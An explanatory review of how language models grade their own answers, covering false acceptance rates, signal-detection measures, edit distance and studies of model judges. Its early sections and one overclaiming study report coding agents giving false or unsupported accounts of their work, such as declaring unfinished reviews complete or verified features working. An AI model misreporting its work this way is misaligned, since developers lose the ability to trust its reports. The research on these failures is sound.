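# Self-assessment leniency in language models: how models grade their own near-miss errors

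## What does it mean for a model to grade its own answer leniently?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue it. People and programs that use these models, for example in chatbots and coding assistants, often ask a model to check its own work. Self-assessment is a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct, made without seeing the right answer, and a model making this judgement is a self-grader. A lenient self-grader accepts many of its wrong answers and rejects few of its right ones.

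One case comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, which are systems in which a language model edits files and runs commands. A developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code, run checks, and found all ten items in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database lacked a column named extra_ips. The missing column may have been the only error, although nobody in the exchange established that everything else worked.

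### The forms that self-assessment takes

The simplest way for a model to grade its own answer is with a yes/no verdict. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, give short answers to trivia questions. They then showed it each question and its answer and asked it to grade the answer with a single letter, Y or N. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked models that read medical images for the same kind of verdict, each time in a fresh conversation so that the model could not rely on its earlier reasoning. In practice, such verdicts serve as feedback in self-correction loops, where the model tries again after a "no" and keeps its answer after a "yes".

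A model can also state its confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked for it as one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). A developer might use such a figure to decide how closely to review a code change. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of success on coding tasks with the actual results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini-3-Pro on 22%, and all three overestimated these rates.

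It is possible to skip the model's words and read a number from its internals. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, shows the model a question and its own answer, asks for "True" or "False", and takes the scores of those two words, pooling variants such as capitals. With ℓT and ℓF for the pooled scores, the model's probability that its answer is right is

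P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓT − ℓF)).

The probability of "True" is 0.5 when "True" and "False" have equal scores, and 0.88 when "True" scores 2 higher. Phalod traces the idea to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses a similar method with "Yes" and "No". This probability suits selective prediction, in which a system answers when the probability is high and otherwise abstains or passes the question on.

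How well the self-check works varies a good deal. Phalod measured how often a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, Qwen-7B got 0.555 when answers were scored by the average likelihood of their words, and the self-check raised this to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, the self-check lowered the small model TinyLlama from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones.

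Another form of self-assessment is critique followed by revision. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to be strict and skeptical, to flag an error only if it can point to a specific mistake, and otherwise to write "No errors found," which counts as accepting the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training that rewards the model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before it finalises them.

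Agents often grade their own work unprompted, by claiming that a task is done. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code to control robots, the agent ends a task by filing a report and a true-or-false claim of success, which an independent verifier then checks. Everyday coding has no such verifier. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers hand off a task and return to a report, which becomes their main account of what changed. Of 435 reports they sampled, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one case, an agent added calls to set up missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist, but the routine being called discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment line. The 37% figure covers all reports, including those on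 work that succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often agents report failed tasks as finished.

### Two kinds of mistake

A grader can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and then grades itself as follows.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as right, is 24 of 40, or 60%. The false rejection rate, the share of right answers that it marks as wrong, is 3 of 60, or 5%. The grader is therefore lenient as defined above. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is (57 + 16) / 100, or 73%, which is fairly high even though it misses most errors.

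One of these rates is a share of the right answers, and the other is a share of the wrong ones. Someone who relies on the grader usually wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right, which also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. In the table, 57 of the 81 accepted answers are right, about 70%. If the same grader, with the same two rates, graded a harder exam on which only 20 of 100 answers were right, it would accept 19 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so only 28% of the accepted answers would be right.

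Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found this pattern in ten command-line agents. They replayed each agent's work up to its first complete solution, scored that solution with the official test, and compared the score with the agent's conclusion from its own checks. The agents passed 90.25% of their correct solutions and caught 61.43% of their wrong ones, but only 51.52% of the solutions they passed were correct.

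### Sensitivity and criterion

A grader with a high false acceptance rate may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may tell them apart fairly well but mark answers correct too readily. Signal-detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence of correctness, and that the grader marks the answer correct when this evidence passes a threshold. Right answers give more evidence on average, but the bell-shaped distributions for right and wrong answers overlap.

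Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in units of their width. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Calling a right answer that the grader accepts a hit, the formulas are

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.98) is 2.05. A d' of zero means that the grader cannot separate right from wrong at all. A negative c means a lean towards accepting, and a positive c a lean towards rejecting.

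Now take two invented graders, each judging 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscerning grader | 33 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 66% | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Generous grader | 49 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 66% | 1.64 | −1.23 |

For the undiscerning grader, d' is 0.41 − (−0.41) = 0.82 and c is −½ (0.41 − 0.41) = 0. For the generous one, d' is 2.05 − 0.41 = 1.64 and c is −½ (2.05 + 0.41) = −1.23. Their accuracy is the same, but different changes would improve it. The generous grader would reach about 79% just by moving its threshold to the midpoint. The undiscerning grader's threshold is already there, so it can improve only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

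Real models show the same split. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a different decision, whether a model should call a software tool. It found two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. Other common summary figures can hide the same kind of difference. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared model graders with human ones and found that graders who agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give total scores more than 10 points off. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out a similar problem with calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every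 answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B was lenient towards its own answers on one task and slightly strict on another. On trivia it accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, for a d' of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. (Kumaran and colleagues call this criterion "conservative", but under the formula a negative c is a lean towards yes, and they also describe a strong bias towards Y.) In the second task, the model labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. On the neutral items it accepted only 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, for a d' of 0.53 and a c of 0.15. Its false acceptance rate was half that on trivia, but it was a much worse grader because it rejected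 nearly half of its right answers. Leniency is therefore not a fixed trait of the model. Dong and colleagues caution that a criterion computed from right/wrong labels depends on the mix of examples in the test, so values of c from different benchmarks do not share a zero point.

### Three claims to test separately

The idea that models grade their own near misses leniently combines three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

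In one sense, a model grades itself leniently when it accepts its own wrong answers too often. Testing this requires a set of the model's own answers, an independent answer key, and two error rates: how often the model accepts wrong answers (false acceptance) and how often it rejects right ones (false rejection). Jin and colleagues tested six models on five medical datasets and found that they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, with false acceptance higher than false rejection in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations. *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.09% of a set of Indian riddles, confirmed all its right answers, and rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. Gemma's results on neutral sentence pairs show the opposite pattern.

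Another claim is that models accept wrong answers most readily when those answers are close to right. An overall false acceptance rate cannot show this. If 60% of the wrong answers are near misses, a grader that accepts only those has the same rate as one that accepts 60% of wrong answers of every kind. Testing the claim therefore requires a measure of closeness. Edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two strings, is one option, but most studies use plausibility or type of error. Thakur and colleagues used type of error and found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were under-specified, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" for "Edward VI". GPT-4 Turbo was grading another model's answers and had the correct ones for reference, so the result is only indirect evidence about self-assessment.

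*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that how close agents came to finishing a file review, measured by the share of files read, hardly affected whether they claimed to have finished it. In 52.8% of the runs that fell short, the agents explicitly claimed a complete review. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the files made this claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them.

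A more negative c on plausible errors does not show that a grader relaxed its standard, because c also falls when the standard is fixed and the errors are harder to detect. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of right answers throughout, and its false acceptance rate rises from 2% on far-fetched errors to 68% on plausible ones. Its c falls from 0 to −1.26, although its threshold has not moved. This happens because c measures the threshold relative to the midpoint between the evidence distributions for right and wrong answers, and plausible errors raise that midpoint by giving more evidence of correctness.

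The remaining claim is that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily because it wrote it. This is related to self-preference, the tendency of models to rate their own text above that of others. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything "Correct" whoever had written it, so it was lenient but showed no sign of favouring its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest errors in its own solutions. But all three models in that comparison also found a weaker model's errors easier to spot, so a difference between how well a model catches its own errors and those of others may only reflect how hard the errors are to spot.

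Jin and colleagues addressed this by having all six of their models judge the same wrong answers from all six, without showing which model wrote each answer. From these judgments, one can estimate the own-error excess, which is how much more likely a model is to accept an error because it is its own, after accounting for the grader's general leniency and for how easily each model's errors fool graders in general. To account for closeness as well, an experimenter would have to match the model's own errors with foils, which are wrong answers from another source that are equally close to the right answer by the same measure.

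## How is closeness to the right answer measured?

To match a model's errors with equally close foils, an experimenter needs a numerical measure of closeness. The most mechanical choice is edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 for work on error-correcting codes. A short program can compute it for any two strings without using their meaning. This makes it repeatable and means it takes little computation, but ignoring meaning also causes most of its faults.

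### Calculating edit distance

Call the model's answer a and the right answer b, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i. Likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + s }

The three options are to delete a character of a, insert a character of b, or pair the two characters. Pairing requires no edit if they match (s = 0) and one substitution if they don't (s = 1).

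Suppose the right answer is 1887 and the model writes 1878. The digits of the model's answer label the rows of the table, and the digits of the right answer label the columns.

| | (nothing) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The cell where the row for 7 meets the second column for 8 takes the smallest of three values. Deleting gives 2, because the cell above holds 1. Inserting also gives 2, because the cell to the left holds 1. Substituting gives 1, because the cell diagonally above and to the left holds 0 and the characters differ. The cell therefore holds 1. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the full strings, which is 2. Damerau–Levenshtein distance, a variant that counts a swap of two neighbouring characters as one edit, would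 give 1.

Three wrong characters are a large error in a year but a small one in a paragraph, so comparisons across answers need a correction for length. The usual correction divides the distance by the length of the longer string, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. "Henry VII" for "Henry VIII" has distance 1, and the longer string has ten characters, so the normalised distance is 0.1. *Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale* (Buszydlik, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2024) instead divides by the length of the right answer, so the figure can exceed 100%. With one style of prompt, it averaged 120.3% on the paper's algebra puzzles.

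### Where character counts mislead

| Answer given | Right answer | Edit distance | Normalised | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VII | Henry VIII | 1 | 0.10 | Names a different king |
| 1878 | 1887 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5% off in value |
| 9887 | 1887 | 1 | 0.25 | 424% off in value |
| The drug is safe for children | The drug is not safe for children | 4 | 0.12 | Reverses the claim |
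| Great Britain | United Kingdom | 13 | 0.93 | None, if the marker accepts both |

By normalised distance, the most dangerous answer in this table is almost the closest, and the only acceptable one is the farthest away.

Numbers show the problem clearly because their errors can be measured in value as well as in characters. Buszydlik and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for sums and products of numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. With a plain prompt, its answers were on average 13% to 18% off in characters and 0.0% off in value. These averages include the right answers, which made up about half. In one example from the paper, the model gave the product of 9163 and 3584 as 32,843,072, when it is 32,840,192. Three of the eight digits are wrong, but the error in value is below 0.01%. Buszydlik and colleagues suggest that a model can infer the first and last digits of a product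 like this from its training data and then make up the middle ones.

Edit distance is no better as a count of mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Most errors fit one of two slips in the column method that schools teach. In a carry slip, the model carries a one when the column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment, it shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. Together the two slips explain 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5.

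Forgetting a carry and misaligning the numbers are each a single mistake, but they can produce very different edit distances. In 4624 + 1413 = 6037, a model that forgets the carry from the hundreds column writes 5037, at distance 1. A model that shifts 4624 one place to the left writes 47653, at distance 4 in a string of five digits. On problems of 40 to 80 digits, Bie and colleagues found that most models' errors formed two clumps, with many carry slips at small distances and many misalignments at large ones. If a self-grader accepted more of the errors at small distances, edit distance alone couldn't establish whether it did so because they were close to the right answer or because carry slips are hard to spot.

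### Measures of value, meaning and kind

For numerical answers, the obvious replacement is relative error, the gap between the given and the right value divided by the right value. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses it to sort errors that the experimenters planted in mathematical solutions. It reports that all three judge models accepted final answers within 1% of the true value more often than answers more than twice the true value. Graders that allow a numerical tolerance, including some used in training, apply the same measure with a cut-off.

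Relative error suits quantities such as prices and weights, but it works poorly for dates because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary. An answer that misses 1887 by a century is only about 5% off, so the difference in years is a better measure. A few very large errors can also dominate an average of relative errors. This must have happened on Buszydlik and colleagues' puzzles, where the average under one prompt was 2,073.6%, with a standard deviation of about 14,100%. A median or a logarithmic scale would describe such errors better.

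When answers are in words, measuring how close one is to the right answer requires comparing their meanings, which can be done with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

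*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) compares edit distance with embeddings as ways of marking answers. Three people compared 500 model answers with the right ones and found that 238 did not match. When used to mark answers right or wrong, edit distance caught 99.2% of those 238, but only 72.6% of the answers it flagged were wrong. This implies that it also flagged about 89 of the 262 acceptable answers, roughly a third. Similarity between sentence embeddings caught 97.9% of the wrong answers and flagged about 65 acceptable ones, a quarter. So embeddings help somewhat with variants such as "Great Britain" and "United Kingdom". But they may also rate wrong answers as close, since texts on the same topic tend to get similar embeddings whether or not they agree. "Henry VII" and "Henry VIII" are probably close in both edit distance and embedding.

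Embedding similarity can also show how many near misses a task produces. In *EYE-Q*, Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) gave six models picture puzzles in which each image stands for a hidden word or phrase, and counted an answer as right only if it matched exactly. They used embedding similarity to check whether this rule was penalising answers that meant the same as the target. Most wrong answers had low similarity to the target in the English, Persian, Arabic and cross-lingual puzzles, so by this measure they were far misses. Such a task would therefore provide few near misses for a study of leniency.

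People can instead sort errors by kind, as Thakur and colleagues did when they separated under-specified answers from wrong names. A reader can then rank an under-specified answer as closer than a wrong name but can't say how much closer, and another reader may rank them differently. Sorting is also slow, unless the task has a known method, like addition, that lets a program assign the categories.

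### Closeness in code

The edit that would fix a wrong program is an unusually concrete measure of how close the program is to correct. Public collections of real bugs store each faulty version with its repaired version. In Defects4J, a widely used collection of bugs from Java projects, about 77% of the repairs touch a single line.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code before each faulty line in 546 bugs from Defects4J, and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and fixed versions. Their score is the average of two similarities. The first is 1 minus the normalised edit distance. The second is the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, gaps allowed) divided by the length of the longer string. A line that scored below 0.4 against both versions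 counted as matching neither. Otherwise, broadly, it counted as matching the version it resembled more. Ten volunteers with programming experience classified 300 completions by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 251 cases (83.7%).

That is respectable agreement about which version a line resembles, but resemblance is a poor guide to how code behaves. In one of these bugs, the faulty code called p1.getPathIterator(null) where the repair called p2.getPathIterator(null). The expressions differ in one character out of 24, which gives a score of 0.96, but the faulty one reads the wrong object. The stored repair is also only one of many possible repairs, so a model could write a correct line that resembles neither version. Guo and colleagues had only single lines, so they could not run the code to test for this.

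### The right answer's rank inside the model

All the measures so far compare the model's output with the right answer. Another approach measures how close the model came to giving the right answer. Suppose a model says somebody is a citizen of Chile when the right answer is Argentina. The two names are 8 edits apart, a normalised distance of 0.89, but Argentina may have been the model's second choice. Conversely, "Iran" is one edit from "Iraq" even if Iraq was never among the model's likely answers.

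In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of or which sport an athlete plays. The right answers came from a fixed set of 62 countries, cities, languages and sports. Each model first answered the question in its own words. It also answered a multiple-choice version, with the same four options shown in four different orders. Rana calls a wrong answer to the open question a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of the four orders, and a gap otherwise. Repeating the question guards against lucky guesses and a bias toward one letter. The right option takes each position once, so a model that always chose A would be right only once.

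| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions answered correctly | 63% | 58% | 67% | 48% |
| Wrong answers that are near misses | 60% | 54% | 52% | 6% |

In the three larger models, more than half of the wrong answers are near misses by this definition. The smallest model's 6% is harder to interpret, because blind guessing would pass the three-out-of-four test in 13 cases out of 256, or 5%. Llama-3.2-1B still answered nearly half of the open questions correctly, so it may simply be bad at multiple choice, a skill that the definition partly measures.

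Rana then looked for signs of near misses inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a long list of numbers, called its state, at the position from which it will answer. For each answer, such as Argentina, Rana averaged the states from all the questions to which the model had given that answer, and called this average the answer's centroid. In each model, the centroid nearest to the state suddenly starts to predict the model's answer well at one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centroid matched the eventual answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15.

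At that layer, Rana ranked the centroids of all answers of the same kind (all the countries, say) by their distance from the state. The right answer's median rank was 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and between 4 and 8 for gaps. The right answer can rank first even when the model gives a different one, because the layer is well before the output.

Rana tested how well this rank separates near misses from gaps by computing how often a randomly chosen near miss scores better than a randomly chosen gap, where 0.5 is chance. The centroid rank scored 0.75 to 0.82 across the four models, and ranking the candidate answers by their probabilities in the model's final output scored 0.77 to 0.82. The model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words in its reply, scored only 0.49 to 0.66. The number of candidates varies by kind of answer, which could distort the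 ranks, so Rana repeated the comparison on countries alone. The centroid rank still scored higher than confidence in every model.

An intervention suggests that the models use these positions. On questions the models had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the state by the difference between the centroids of the right answer and the answer given. Late in the network, these shifts corrected 83% to 97% of the answers, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Before the layer where answers become readable, they corrected at most 1%.

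This measure is useful for research on self-assessment because it captures what the model had available, which neither spelling nor numerical value does. But Rana tested models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on questions with a short list of possible answers, and an essay or a proof has no such list. The multiple-choice test also shows the model the right answer, which a model grading its own work doesn't see. A model might pick Argentina from four options and still approve "Chile" when it sees that answer alone. Rana did not ask the models to grade their replies, so his results show how common near misses are, but not how leniently models grade them.

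### Plotting self-acceptance against distance

A direct test of the claim about near misses would plot the share of wrong answers that a model accepts against their distance from the right answer. The experimenter starts by listing several accepted references for each question, such as "United Kingdom", "UK" and "Great Britain", and takes the distance to the nearest one:

distance = min over references r of [ D(answer, r) / length of the longer string ]

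The measured distance also depends on how the answer is extracted from the reply. Bie and colleagues removed commas from the models' replies and kept whichever run of digits came closest to the true sum. This is fair to the model, but it shortens the distances when a reply contains several numbers. A study of self-assessment should measure the same final answer that it shows the grader.

The model then judges each of its answers in a fresh conversation, without seeing the references. It should also judge its right answers, to measure the false rejection rate, but these answers have distance 0 and don't belong on the curve.

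Next, the experimenter sorts the wrong answers into distance bins, such as up to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and above 0.5, and plots the acceptance rate in each. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* uses this layout for planted errors and adds 95% Wilson intervals, which give a plausible range for a share and remain reliable when a bin holds few cases. The interval runs from 55% to 93% if a model accepts 12 of 15 answers in a bin, and narrows to between 73% and 86% if it accepts 120 of 150. Some bins will hold few cases whatever the experimenter does. In long addition, for example, most edit distances fall near the two ends of the range, with few in the middle.

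Even a steep curve may have little to do with closeness. One wrong character puts a four-digit year at distance 0.25 and a forty-character sentence at 0.025, so long answers crowd into the nearest bins. If models also approve long answers more readily, the curve will slope for that reason. Question difficulty could do the same, since a model probably produces more near misses where it half knows the answer. So could task type, if one dataset supplies most of the near misses and another most of the far ones. A logistic regression can hold these factors steady:

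log-odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × log(length) + β₃ × difficulty + task type + question

The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Difficulty can be the share of other models that get the question wrong. The last term gives each question its own baseline, which works best when the model has answered each question several times and has produced both near and far misses on it. Jin and colleagues used this type of model, called a mixed-effects model, to study authorship, and reported an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the grader is also the writer. Here the coefficient of interest is β₁. If it were −3, each extra 0.1 of distance would multiply the odds by 0.74, so an acceptance rate of 60% would drop to about 53%. Anyone running this regression should repeat it with another measure of closeness, because a slope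 that appears only with edit distance may be an effect of spelling.

The last check is whether the answers marked wrong are actually wrong. Suppose a bin holds 100 such answers, but 20 are acceptable variants missing from the references. A model that accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones will accept 59 of the 100, so its false acceptance rate will look 9 points too high. Under embedding similarity, missed variants fall mostly in the nearest bins, where accepting them looks like leniency towards near misses. Under edit distance, variants in spelling or punctuation also fall in the nearest bins, but a variant like "Great Britain" falls in the farthest bin and can hide real leniency.

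People therefore need to clean the labels, and they should read a sample from every bin without knowing the distance or the model's verdict. A model doing this job might accept wrong answers. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo as a marker on the 500 human-checked answers. It never marked an acceptable answer wrong, but it accepted about a third of the wrong ones even though it was given the correct answer.

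## Do models accept wrong answers more often when they are nearly right?

A short search found no study that plots how often a model accepts its own wrong answers against their edit distance from the right ones. The closest substitute is an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues that sorted wrong answers into three levels of plausibility. In it, Gemma 3 27B, the model that accepted 68% of its own wrong trivia answers, accepted plausible errors far more often than absurd ones.

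### Three grades of wrong answer

Kumaran and colleagues took 1,929 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three wrong answers, or foils, for each. A hard foil is plausible, close in meaning to the right answer and of the same kind. An easy foil is on the same topic but clearly wrong, and an unrelated foil comes from another domain. For the question of which country won the 1978 football World Cup (Argentina), the three might be the Netherlands, Iceland and the trombone. Gemma judged its original answer and each foil with a single Y or N. The prompt for the foils used "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". Gemma could then give a different answer.

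| Answer shown | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 | |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 | 75% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 | 93% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 | 99% |

Gemma accepted hard foils about 15 times as often as unrelated ones. Its average stated confidence was 0.31 for hard foils, 0.12 for the intermediate type and 0.06 for unrelated ones. Every question appeared with all three foils, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain these results.

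The criterion c moves towards zero as the foils get worse, but it would do so even under a fixed threshold, because worse foils are easier to detect. Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition. If the share of right answers accepted stays at 98% and only the false acceptance rate changes, the formula for c gives −1.14, −0.78, −0.41 and 0.00 going down the table, which is close to the reported values. A fixed threshold therefore accounts for most of the change. (The figures for unrelated foils don't quite fit together. A false acceptance rate of 2% and a d' of 5.08 imply a c of about −0.49, so the exact values in that row deserve little weight.)

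The experiment defines its foils partly by how easy they are to reject, which weakens it as a test of closeness. An easy foil had to be an answer that anyone with basic knowledge should reject, and an unrelated one had to be immediately and obviously wrong. It is therefore not very surprising that Gemma rejected these foils more easily. The result shows that Gemma's and GPT-4o's judgments about which answers look wrong largely match. Showing that distance from the truth matters in itself would require choosing foils by a rule that doesn't refer to how convincing they are, such as taking the previous monarch, the one before that, and so on.

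### Where the model's own errors fall

Gemma accepted its own errors nearly twice as often as hard foils, the most plausible errors that GPT-4o could write, so its own errors seem to be even closer to the right answers. But Kumaran and colleagues did not measure how close they were. The only evidence of their closeness is how often Gemma accepted them, which closeness is supposed to explain.

The two rates also cover different questions, since the 31% is an average over all 1,929 and the 59% covers only those that Gemma got wrong. Gemma knew the answer to most of the questions, and a model that knows Argentina won in 1978 can easily reject the Netherlands. When Gemma replaced a foil, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own errors in the main experiment.

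This difference could account for the whole gap. In the main experiment, Gemma answered 75.5% of questions correctly. Suppose the same was true of the 1,929, and that on the questions it got wrong, Gemma accepted 59% of hard foils, the same rate as for its own errors. The overall rate would then be 31% if it accepted 22% of hard foils on the other questions, which is plausible. A fair comparison would be between Gemma's own errors and hard foils on the same missed questions, but the published rates do not separate those questions out.

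After giving its verdicts in the main experiment, Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers (49%), compared with 75% of hard foils. It changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just accepted with a "Y". A system that stops at the first "Y" would miss these revisions.

### One small bug in correct code

Researchers can also create near misses by introducing small errors into something correct. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this with computer code in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, and their results are evidence against the idea that small errors are the hardest to catch.

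Eight models judged functions written by people and by the same eight models. The functions came from CoderEval, a set of Java and Python problems with tests that check each solution. A judge saw a task description and one function, reasoned step by step, and then answered yes or no on whether the function was correct. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests.

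Crupi and colleagues tested whether the models' correct verdicts came from understanding or luck. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had accepted, and used a mutation tool, which makes small random changes to code, to produce a buggy version of each. They also made an equivalent version of each function by rewriting the code without changing its behavior, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, renaming a variable or swapping two independent lines. A judge that understood the code should reject the buggy version and accept the equivalent one.

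| Code shown to GPT-4 Turbo | Right code accepted | Wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original Java functions | 72% | 50% |
| Original Python functions | 46% | 35% |
| Altered Java functions | 79% | 12% or less |
| Altered Python functions | 64% | 3% |

Code with a single mutation almost certainly differs from correct code by fewer characters than most of the natural failures do. Yet GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly all of the mutations and missed half of the natural failures in Java. Its sensitivity (d') was 0.58 on the original Java code and at least 1.98 on the mutated Java code.

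Some of that success comes from a general tendency to reject altered code, even when the change is harmless. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the harmless Java versions and 36% of the harmless Python ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected 46% and 54%, so its catching at least 88% of the bugs is much weaker evidence that it can tell buggy code from correct code. The test was also easier because it used only functions whose originals both models had already judged correctly. Random mutations, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted line, may also be easier to spot than a programmer's own mistakes.

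For each of the eight judges, Crupi and colleagues inspected 15 natural errors that the judge had accepted as correct. They attributed 37% of these to faulty behaviour that the judge missed, such as the absence of a check for empty values that the description had asked for. In another 32%, the judge lacked information about which other parts of the project the function needed to use. Such code can read well even when it is far from correct in edit distance. So for code, plausibility seems to matter more than the number of wrong characters.

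These judges mostly graded code they hadn't written, and they reasoned before giving a verdict, while Gemma answered with a single letter. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would grade a one-character bug in its own code.

### Seven faults in a data-science project

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, planted errors in a longer piece of work, a set of scripts that download and analyse earthquake data and a short paper on the results. Alexander made seven copies, each with one fault, and had each of seven models mark the original and every copy three times, with a report on whether the code ran. The marks are percentages, averaged over all the graders.

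| Planted fault | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Random numbers presented as real earthquake data | 14 |
| Model leaves out an adjustment that the paper describes | 90 |
| Wrong main finding in the headline result | 92 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 |
| Wrong data source named | 93 |
| Causal claim for a model that shows only association | 93 |
| Broken reference to a table | 95 |

All seven copies are equally near misses by number of faults, but only the invented data changed the marks much. Six graders gave that copy zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%.

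The marking scheme produced much of this pattern, which could be mistaken for leniency towards small errors. Under its rules, a project with generated data gets zero. Cross-references are worth 1 point out of 108, so a grader who noticed the broken one could take off less than 1%. The tests are worth 4 points, or 3.7%, and the average mark for the copy with empty tests fell by 3, most of what the scheme allowed. A grader can therefore notice a fault and still give a high mark, so marks are a poor substitute for the yes/no verdicts that define false acceptance.

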